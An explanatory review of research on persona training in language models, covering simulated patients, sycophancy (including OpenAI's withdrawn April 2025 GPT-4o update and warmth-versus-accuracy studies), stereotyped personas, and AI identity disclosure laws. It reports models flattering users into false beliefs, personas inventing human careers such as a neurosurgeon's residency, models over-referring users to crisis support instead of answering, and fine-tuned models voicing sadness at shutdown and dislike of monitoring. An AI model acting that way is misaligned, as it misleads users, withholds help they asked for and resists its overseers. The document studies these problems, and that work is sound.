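Several randomised trials have tested whether simulated patients help medical students, with mixed results. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) gave 22 students three months of access to an AI patient on top of their normal course, while 28 others took the course alone. The researchers prompted the AI to play a patient who knew little about medicine and was reluctant to volunteer information. The AI group's exam scores rose more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and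 a trial this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, 82 students practised for two hours with either an AI patient or a person playing a patient. The AI group scored slightly higher on communication (18.53 versus 17.33) but completed more practice sessions. A larger trial with 378 students, which Wang and colleagues cite, found AI patients less effective than actors. None of these trials compared a more consistent AI patient with a less consistent one.

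Zhang and colleagues trained sales and hiring agents with either UserLM-R1 or DeepSeek-R1 simulating the other person. The agents trained with UserLM-R1 performed better, especially with assertive customers on a budget and with demanding experts. The two simulators had nearly the same score for role authenticity (95.21 and 94.29) but differed much more in how they pursued their goals, so the benefit probably came from practising against a tougher opponent.

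In forecasting, Customer-R1 shows that the right persona improves predictions of whether a shopper will buy. This benefit comes from accurate information about the person, not from consistency. Haase and colleagues' simulated patients were almost perfectly consistent, but a forecast based on them would be wrong in the same direction every time.

To isolate the effect of consistency, researchers could train two tutors on separate groups of simulated students. Both groups would know the same things and respond equally well to good teaching, but one would contradict itself less often. Each tutor would then teach real students, and comparing how much those students learned would show whether training the simulated students to be more consistent was worthwhile.

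## When does persona training make an agent tell users what they want to hear?

Persona training makes an agent tell users what they want to hear when the reward, or the examples the model copies, favours pleasing the user and nothing penalises being wrong. The best-known case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days in spring 2025. Later experiments suggest that training a model to sound warm can also make it less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much of the lost accuracy comes from the warmth itself.

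Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user instead of being accurate or giving good advice. It is usually a side effect of training, but a developer can also train it on purpose, as Maiya and colleagues did with one of their 11 personas.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

A reward model learns to score agreement higher if the people whose comparisons train it sometimes choose the reply that agrees with them over the one that is right. The usual reference for this explanation is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites it for the possibility that raters implicitly reward warmth over correctness.

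Raters don't need a strong bias for this to matter. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it 10% of the time before reinforcement learning. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. A standard reward model would then score it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Under the KL-penalised goal, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.405/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new odds are

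$$\frac{\pi(\text{agree})}{\pi(\text{disagree})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times e^{0.405/0.1} \approx 6.4$$

so the model would agree about 86% of the time. A KL penalty ten times as strong would hold it to about 14%, but it would also hold back whatever useful behaviour the reward was meant to teach. The same arithmetic applies when a simulated user or an LLM judge supplies the preference.

### The GPT-4o update

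OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that told users what they wanted to hear. The company rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

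OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

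A small change in reward weights can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.14 higher overall. At 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.02 higher, and GRPO would reinforce it even with that small a lead. OpenAI hasn't published its weights and calls its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

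The company's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other things, and the update had just started to use those ratings as a reward. The test therefore partly measured what the model had been trained to increase, so it wasn't an independent check. Abdulhai and colleagues' evaluation had a similar problem, because the same judge supplied both the reward and the main test score.

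Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour will be grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to quantify, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, a user may press thumbs-up on a reply that encourages a bad decision and only regret the decision later.

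### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a warm persona can make a model sycophantic without any reward for user approval. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Any sycophancy therefore had to come from the examples or from tendencies the models already had.

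The researchers tested each model on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, before and after warmth training. On plain questions, the training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in general knowledge (4.9 points). The paper's headline figure of 10 to 30 points is above that average, so it seems to describe particular models and conditions.

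The gap between the warm and original models also varied with personal remarks added to the questions. It widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and narrowed to 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model, so the warm models didn't simply respond to praise by agreeing more. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that he thinks it is. The original model corrects him, while the warm model sympathises and tells him he's right. When questions included a false belief like this, warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. But the gap was still 6.8 points, more than half as large, when the user expressed neither and so gave the model nothing to agree with. Sycophancy therefore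 can't be the whole explanation.

General damage from fine-tuning doesn't easily explain it either. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, which test broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 6.99 points higher after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length.

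In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned cold versions of Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning it to be warm.

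Maiya and colleagues' loving version of Qwen likewise did worse on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods.

### Is warmth really to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the decline comes from the training data. They rebuilt the dataset of ChatGPT conversations with 15,870 examples and used it to train three models, each with about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

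The version with no change of tone often did as badly as the warm one or worse. For instance, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% in both. The tests mostly consist of short factual questions, so training on long, varied conversations may make a model worse at them whatever its tone.

This seems to contradict the results for the cold models, which mostly kept their accuracy after training on similar conversations, but the two controls differ. The cold models were trained on rewritten replies, whereas Shi and colleagues' control was trained on the old ChatGPT replies, unedited and with their faults. The cold models were also much larger and were trained on about a tenth as many conversations. Comparing warm and cold rewrites of the same replies is a fairer test of tone, and it suggests that warmth reduces accuracy. But nobody has run the cold control on small models, where fine-tuning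 by itself may do more harm.

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resemble the tests more closely. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, which they call adaptive, replies were direct for mathematics, firm when a user was wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. The table gives scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Higher scores indicate more honesty.

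| Model | Untrained | ChatGPT data, original tone | ChatGPT data, warm | Matched data, warm | Matched data, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 34% | 42% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 63% | 65% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 42% | 57% | 55% | 62% |

On the ChatGPT data, the warm models were more honest than those with the original tone, which supports Shi and colleagues. On the matched data, the warm models were less honest than both the adaptive and the untrained ones. MASK has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, and the adaptive models were also trained directly to correct users. Still, the paper's claim that warmth "is not the root cause" is stronger than these results support. Its discussion is more careful, attributing the problem to both the data and the tone.

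Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test is also quite different. It describes a user with an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks the model to choose an answer. The untrained models matched the user's opinion in 94–96% of cases, which left little room for warmth to make them more sycophantic. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so matching the user's opinion isn't the same as confirming a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat.

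In this study, the researchers added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions and gave them to Llama and DeepSeek. Honesty on MASK rose in all six versions of the models, but accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five. Untrained Llama's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. Those referrals were unhelpful, but they reflect excessive caution rather than sycophancy.

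Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects in current assistants may be different.

### Two characters and a false claim

A role-playing agent can also tell users what they want to hear when they are wrong about its character. In two published examples, trained characters responded to such users in opposite ways.

In the RAIDEN-R1 example, a user compliments the character by asking whether it hasn't won 385 Employee of the Month awards in a row, though its profile says 374. The untrained model doesn't notice the difference. The trained model notices it while reasoning, but also recognises that the user is being kind, and accepts the praise without correcting the number. Wang and colleagues concede that this reply may score badly, but praise it as a sign of "enhanced emotional intelligence".

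In an example from *CRPO*, models play Xiaoming, a 20-year-old in Ho Chi Minh City who struggles to support herself and has already said that she has no holidays. The user says her work must be quite flexible and asks why she has no time. A model trained with another algorithm, OAR, agrees that her business is flexible. The model trained with CRPO repeats that she has no holidays and has to work every day.

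Whether leaving the number uncorrected is good acting should depend on the character's profile, since a proud character would probably insist on the exact figure. Wang and colleagues justify the reply only by its tact, not by this character's personality. The same tact would be a fault in a simulated patient. If a medical student misstates the patient's dose and the patient politely doesn't correct it, the student doesn't find out about the mistake.

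The rewards help explain the difference. RAIDEN-R1's single-keyword check excluded yes-or-no questions like the one about the awards, so training did little to encourage the model to contradict users. CRPO's model was rewarded for stating what matters in a reply. Just before answering, it named "memory" as the focus and wrote that Xiaoming has no holidays, which makes it harder to then agree that her work is flexible.

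But the rewards can't explain everything, because the OAR model also declared a focus. It chose "engagement" and went along with the user. The two models' average memory scores on CharacterBench were close (4.525 for CRPO and 4.450 for OAR), so another conversation might have turned out the other way. A proper test would give each model false claims about many characters and count separately how often it notices the error and how often it corrects it, since the character with 374 awards shows that these are different skills.

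### Adapting to a user or flattering one

Some developers now reward an agent for satisfying the user over a whole conversation. In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and the University of Wisconsin–Madison trained Qwen2.5 7B this way with simulated users. Each user has a personality, a problem and a preference that the model has to infer.

One of them is Yining, a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a more successful cousin. She wants someone to listen and acknowledge that she has been trying hard. If the assistant gives advice or mentions successful designers, she withdraws and her answers get shorter.

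Claude Sonnet 4 plays the user for up to eight rounds and also judges the conversation. The reward is the judge's score at the end, from 0 to 1, which takes earlier mistakes and recoveries into account. PB-GRPO changes how GRPO turns these scores into advantages. It still subtracts the average for the user's own conversations, but it divides by the spread of scores across a "bucket" of users with similar preferences:

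$$\hat A_{q,i} = \frac{r_{q,i} - \mu_q}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{q,i}$ is the score of conversation $i$ with user $q$, $\mu_q$ is that user's average score, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of scores in bucket $k$. Suppose four conversations with one user score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and four with another score 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42. Ordinary GRPO gives the best conversation in each group the same advantage, +1.41. If the two users share a bucket, PB-GRPO gives +1.99 for the 0.6 and only +0.20 for the 0.42, so small score differences, which may be noise, count for less.

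On 100 new simulated users, the trained model reached a satisfaction score above 0.70 in 63.75% of conversations, compared with 54.63% for ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked the judge's scores.

The judge's rubric covers the hidden preference, the user's personality, their emotions, relevance to the situation and consistency over the conversation, but not accuracy. Listening to Yining instead of advising her is a good adaptation because it changes how the assistant helps without requiring it to say anything false. But if a user's hidden preference was to be told that a dangerous diet is safe, an assistant could score well on all five items by agreeing.

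*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a "boundary failure" between social alignment and epistemic integrity. A developer could test for this by having users with different personalities and opinions ask the same factual question. The answers may differ in tone, length and order, but the facts should stay the same. For example, the model is being sycophantic if a user who wants bluntness gets the answer that a diet is dangerous, but a user who wants approval gets the answer that it is safe.

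The reward should also not let high satisfaction make up for a false answer. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.9 for satisfaction and 0 for accuracy, and an honest one scores 0.5 and 1. If the reward is a weighted average with 80% of the weight on satisfaction, the flattering reply gets 0.72 and the honest one 0.60. If the two scores are multiplied instead, the flattering reply gets 0 and the honest one 0.5. Multiplying only works where a program or judge can tell what is accurate, which is much easier for a medical fact than for advice about a user's father.

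Scoring the whole conversation isn't enough by itself to discourage flattery, because eight rounds of it can please a user throughout, and the consequences of bad advice usually come after the conversation ends. The simulated users would need to return after following the advice, and their satisfaction would need to depend on what happened.

### Personas that have to disagree

Sycophancy could also make some characters hard to play. Leins and colleagues suggest that it may draw a model away from personas that depart from socially expected behaviour, such as their student with ADHD. They tested only moderate and severe versions of this persona, because earlier work had found negligible drift in mild and default ones. That difference is consistent with a pull towards ordinary, agreeable behaviour, but it could also be because a mild persona has fewer symptoms to lose.

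In several simulations described earlier, the character gave in to what the other speaker wanted. Simulated depressed patients recovered after a few kind words, Cook and colleagues' virtual patients accepted suggestions too readily, and simulated customers fell for a false deadline.

Sycophancy explains Leins and colleagues' own results less well, because the student's symptoms faded even with a neutral partner who wasn't trying to persuade the student that they were improving. To measure the effect of agreement, researchers could pair the same patient with one partner who keeps suggesting that things are improving and another who doesn't. If the patient recovers only with the first, agreement is the likely cause.

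Reinforcement learning can counter the tendency to agree when the reward favours resisting persuasion. Abdulhai and colleagues used a reward that made simulated patients keep their symptoms even when a therapist reassured them, and UserLM-R1 used one that made simulated customers defend their interests. Agreeable simulated users are a particular problem when an assistant is trained on user satisfaction, because they may reward advice that a real person would reject.

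### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

The simplest remedy is an instruction, such as the "accuracy first" prompt, which tells the model to be factually correct, put warmth second, and correct wrong beliefs clearly. Shi and colleagues compared this prompt of theirs with a minimal one and with the one Ibrahim and colleagues had used to make replies warm. In the table, "independence" is the share of answers that don't match the user's opinion, and empathy is a judge's score from 1 to 5 on mental health questions.

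| Model and prompt | Independence | MASK honesty | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, minimal | 3.7% | 50.4% | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, warm | 5.0% | 38.4% | 4.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy first | 22.8% | 84.8% | 3.78 |
| GPT-4o mini, minimal | 6.9% | 12.0% | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o mini, warm | 7.6% | 44.0% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o mini, accuracy first | 11.0% | 66.4% | 3.79 |

The accuracy-first prompt made both models much more honest, and slightly more empathetic than the minimal prompt did. But the minimal prompt forbids emotional language, so it is a low baseline for empathy. The warm prompt scored far higher on empathy. Both models still sided with the user's opinion in more than three-quarters of cases.

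Adaptive training on the matched data helped less with sycophancy. Independence rose from 3.7% to 9.6% in Llama, from 6.4% to 7.9% in Qwen and from 4.3% to 5.6% in DeepSeek. No model improved in both honesty and empathy. Qwen's MASK score rose and its empathy score fell, while Llama and DeepSeek scored lower on MASK and higher on empathy. Shi and colleagues are right that a model doesn't have to use the same warm tone for everything, but they haven't yet trained one that is reliably both warmer and more honest.

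Their only reinforcement learning experiment, a single run on Qwen2.5 7B, mainly rewarded empathy. The model became more empathetic, but also less honest, worse at recalling facts and slightly more sycophantic. Both research teams propose the obvious next step, which is to reward warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. Either method would need testing on sad users with false beliefs, because the warm models made the most mistakes with them.

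## Whom does a consistent persona misrepresent?

A consistent persona can misrepresent the people it is meant to resemble, and it can mislead users about who is talking to them. For example, a simulated blind woman may bring up her blindness whatever the question, and a simulated neurosurgeon may tell a patient about a residency that never took place. Neither persona contradicts its profile, so rewarding persona consistency corrects neither problem and could make the second worse.

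### When the persona is a steady stereotype

A profile such as "a woman with impaired vision" leaves the model to supply her opinions, experiences and manner. If the model always supplies the same stereotype, it never contradicts the profile or itself. Haase and colleagues' simulated eating disorder patients were stereotyped in this way.

One early test for such stereotypes needed no human data. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of people, on topics such as health and computers. They define a caricature by two criteria. A classifier must be able to distinguish the persona's comments from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic (individuation), and the comments must be more about the persona than about the topic (exaggeration). The score for exaggeration is

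$$\frac{c_{\text{both}} - c_{\text{topic}}}{c_{\text{persona}} - c_{\text{topic}}}$$

Each $c$ measures how far a set of texts leans towards words typical of the persona rather than the topic. The three sets are the persona's comments on the topic, an unspecified person's comments on the topic, and the persona's comments with no topic given. If their values are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 respectively, the score is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The persona's comments on the topic are then three-quarters of the way from discussing the topic to discussing being that kind of person.

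In the forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores, while men and women had the lowest. Broad topics produced more caricature than specific questions. For example, when the topic was computers, the nonbinary persona wrote about identity and activism. The measure misses some stereotypes, though. Despite the low scores for women, one simulated woman who was given no topic praised her new vacuum cleaner.

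Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 only with itself, so they couldn't tell how far its portrayals were from real people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared models with people, using 3,200 participants and 16 American identity groups. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined its members would. Four models, including GPT-4, were told to speak from the perspectives of the same groups, and each gave 100 answers per question.

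The first problem was misportrayal, in which a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than what its members write themselves. Wang and colleagues applied six measures of similarity to the four models, giving 24 comparisons per group for each question. When the question was what life is like for the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the counts were 15, 27 and 32 out of 48. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not fully seeing images of crowds at the border.

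Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely identifies its author's background. A passage that mentions blind people may well be by a sighted person. White people seldom remark on their own race, so passages that mention being white often come from people who aren't.

The second problem was flattening: a model's 100 answers varied less than those of 100 people. This held for all four models on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. The models' non-binary personas often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored, whereas one human participant said he uses both he/him and they/them.

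Wang and colleagues blame flattening on training that rewards the most likely text, but this can't be the full explanation. The usual training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, and such a model would give varied answers when sampled. Later training is a more likely cause. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that some instruction-tuned models tend to give the most common response, and Wang and colleagues also suspect alignment training in the GPT models. Reinforcement learning could add to the effect by amplifying a judge's slight preference for familiar portrayals.

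Some simple changes help a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, but didn't do the same for White personas. Making GPT-4's word choice more random turned its answers into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's. Demographic labels aren't needed if the aim is only to collect a wide range of ideas, since invented biographies with pets and favourite meals gave the widest range in three of the four models.

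Both studies tested models from 2023, so these effects may be larger or smaller now, but Haase and colleagues' 2026 study shows that newer simulations can still rely on a stereotype.

### Five patients with the right average

A group of simulated patients can be too uniform even if every one of them is plausible. Suppose five real patients and five simulated ones all fit the profile "has depression and sleeps badly", and a clinician rates their hopelessness from 0 to 10:

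| Group | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.83 |
| Simulated patients | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.63 |

Every simulated patient can score 1.0 for prompt-to-line consistency, and the group's average rating exactly matches that of the real patients, but the simulated ratings have less than a quarter of the real spread. If patients who rate 8 or higher need urgent help, two of the real patients do but none of the simulated ones do, so a therapist model trained with this simulated group would not be trained on any urgent cases.

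A reward that scores one reply or one conversation at a time can't detect this, because each simulated patient is plausible on its own. The trainer would have to compare the spread across a whole batch of simulated patients with the spread in real data, or assign each simulated patient a severity drawn from real records and reward the model for matching it.

### The case for simulating people

Simulated participants are cheap and immediately available, and distressing material can't hurt them. Cheng and colleagues recount that several research teams have used language models to reproduce the results of social science experiments and opinion surveys. In one of these studies, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 personas that combined ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. The right shopper's persona also improved Customer-R1's predictions of who would buy.

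These successes don't rule out flattening. Wang and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, asked for free text instead of multiple-choice answers, and looked at differences between individuals instead of population averages. The five patients above would pass a test of averages. Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive, and they accept that simulation can be reasonable for pilot studies, or where involving people would cost too much or expose them to harm.

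Cheng and colleagues doubt two common ways of validating a simulation. One is to check whether the model reproduces published results, which it may do because they were in its training data. The other is to ask people whether a portrayal is believable, which they judge poorly because they accept stereotypes more readily about groups they know little about. A better test would compare the model's answers with unpublished human answers to the same questions, in their variety as well as their average.

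Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, and carers have often spoken for autistic people who wanted something different. Wang and colleagues argue that replacing such groups with a model continues this history of speaking for them. This objection would apply even if the simulation were accurate.

### A neurosurgeon with no training

A persona that misrepresents the speaker misleads the user. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open models with four professional personas and two neutral prompts. In 50 conversations per prompt, each model answered four questions about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. An LLM judge checked whether each answer acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that the speaker was an AI.

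| Persona | Answers that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

On the first question, the rate was 35.4% for the financial adviser persona and 3.8% for the neurosurgeon persona. In one conversation, the neurosurgeon persona described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

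None of the questions asked directly whether the speaker was an AI. A low disclosure rate therefore means that the models didn't mention being AIs, sometimes inventing a human career instead, and doesn't show that they would deny it if asked. The models were also prompted to be human professionals. The neurosurgeon's prompt included 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the financial adviser's included hundreds of clients, so the profession itself may not explain the difference between the two.

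The models' average disclosure rates across the professional personas ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and larger models didn't reliably disclose more. Diep also tested changes to the neurosurgeon's prompt. Telling the models that they were role-playing lowered disclosure from 22.7% to 12.4%, while adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, though the effect varied by model, and in one model disclosure fell by 8 points.

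A consistency reward would discourage the model from honestly disclosing that it is an AI. Suppose the policy writes four answers about how the neurosurgeon learned her profession. Three describe a residency, and the fourth explains that the speaker is an AI. A judge that checks only for contradictions with the profile scores them 1, 1, 1 and 0. Under GRPO, each invented career then gets an advantage of +0.58, and the honest answer gets −1.73. This effect is a prediction from how the reward works, because Diep tested only prompts, not training.

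### Training a model to claim feelings

A model can identify itself as an AI and still mislead users about what kind of thing it is. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used GRPO to train five small models (up to 8 billion parameters) to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", and trained the models on 90 of them.

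The reward was a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly an answer suggested that the speaker had an inner life. The judge was the original version of the same model, instructed to consider desires, emotions and subjective awareness, and to ignore AI identity, the body and logical consistency. The score did not depend on whether the answer was true, so "I'm an AI, and I dread being switched off" could score highly even if nothing in the model corresponded to dread.

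For comparison, the researchers trained a second version of each model with the sign of the reward reversed. Asked whether the end of its existence made it anxious, a Qwen3 4B model trained with the original reward answered yes and described awareness of mortality as part of being human. The version trained with the reversed reward answered that, as an AI, it had no consciousness or emotions. When asked whether they were human, models trained to express feelings still answered that they were AIs.

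The two versions scored similarly on most general tests. The models that claimed feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA in all five cases. On BBQ, a test of social bias, they scored up to 3.6 points lower when the text left the answer open and up to 1.5 points higher when it contained the answer. They also answered slightly more questions correctly on a sycophancy test in which most questions included a user's opinion.

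That last result is weak evidence of independence. In Qwen3 4B, the gain of 0.21 points was smaller than the variation between training runs. The models that claimed feelings also gave a recognisable answer more often, so they had more chances to match the correct one. When the researchers challenged a first answer, the Llama model changed it 2.9 points more often than its reverse-trained counterpart did.

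All these differences are between the two trained versions. Ishikawa and colleagues chose this comparison because extra training of any kind tends to lower a model's scores. But the comparison can't show whether claiming feelings made a model less truthful or denying them made it more truthful, and the paper gives no benchmark scores for the original models.

The experiment does show that a model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of what, if anything, it experiences. Using 90 questions and a reward, the researchers trained a model to say it has feelings, and by reversing the reward they trained one to deny it. Ishikawa and colleagues take no position on whether models have feelings, but they think current training suppresses expressions of feeling more than necessary, and that allowing them could help build friendlier relationships with users. They also warn that human-like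 behaviour may lead users to trust a system too much.

The claims may extend beyond questions about feelings. Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on claims of being conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down and dislike of having their reasoning monitored, although the training text mentioned neither.

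### When a character should step out

Staying in character conflicts with honesty only when someone might take the character's words as true. A user who asks to talk to Socrates isn't deceived when Socrates claims to be Athenian. Anthropic's constitution likewise exempts role-play that a user has set up from its rules on honesty.

Consent has to come from the person who might be deceived. A company that writes a neurosurgeon persona knows it is fiction, but a patient who opens the chat may not. Diep argues that a product offering factual help should make clear which parts of its self-description are invented. Cautious advice isn't enough, since the simulated neurosurgeon acknowledged uncertainty but kept the fictional career that gave users a reason to believe her.

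A user's consent to the fiction can also end during a conversation. "Are you human?" may be a line in a story or a real question from someone who has begun to wonder. Anthropic's constitution doesn't allow Claude to deny being an AI to a person who sincerely wants to know. Sincerity is hard to recognise, especially in a long relationship with a companion character. One clue is whether the answer could affect something outside the story, such as whether the user stops taking a medicine or sends money.

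When in doubt, it makes sense for a character to disclose that it is an AI, because a false denial may lead to a bad decision, while an unnecessary admission only interrupts the scene. The character can admit it in one sentence and then continue. In training exercises, the organiser can avoid most of the problem by telling students beforehand that the patient is an AI.

A risk of harm can justify dropping the persona even when everyone has agreed to the fiction, but only if the risk is real. Alex, the simulated patient, might talk about suicide so that a student can practise responding, and the exercise would be useless if the agent dropped the role every time he did. But if the student admits to having suicidal thoughts, the agent should stop playing Alex and help the student find support.

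Training could include these exceptions. The judge would need to see the whole conversation and count an honest answer to a sincere question as correct. The training data would also need similar questions asked within a story. Otherwise the model could learn to announce that it is an AI whenever the subject comes up.

### What the law requires

Several recent laws address the same problems, mostly by placing duties on the company rather than the character. California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, requires operators to give clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, even if the user doesn't ask (ETO AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, repeat the reminder at least every three hours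 (copy of the law from the firm Sidley). The law exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game and chatbots used only for customer service (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025).

The European Union's duty is broader. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they know it is an AI. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). There is an exception where this is obvious to a reasonably informed person, but the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly, as the law firm William Fry notes. The guidelines aren't binding, but they are likely to shape how national authorities enforce the rule, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act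 Update* (2026).

China's rules on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Ordinary customer service is again outside their scope. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists requirements for safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and older people.

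California and China also require companies to respond to danger to users. In California, operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Article 13 of the Chinese rules requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and act on them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

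A second Californian law, AB 489, restricts what the persona may claim. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), it bans AI products whose advertising or functionality falsely implies a health-care licence, and it can be enforced against both developers and deployers. LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) shows that the governor approved the law in October 2025. A medical service whose chatbot claims to be a licensed neurosurgeon could therefore break this law even if an on-screen notice identifies the chatbot as an AI. The law covers only health professions, so it wouldn't stop the financial adviser from inventing qualifications.

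Claims of feeling are harder to correct with a notice that the chatbot isn't human. The outputs of Ishikawa and colleagues' models already identified them as AIs, so such a notice wouldn't contradict their claims of anxiety.
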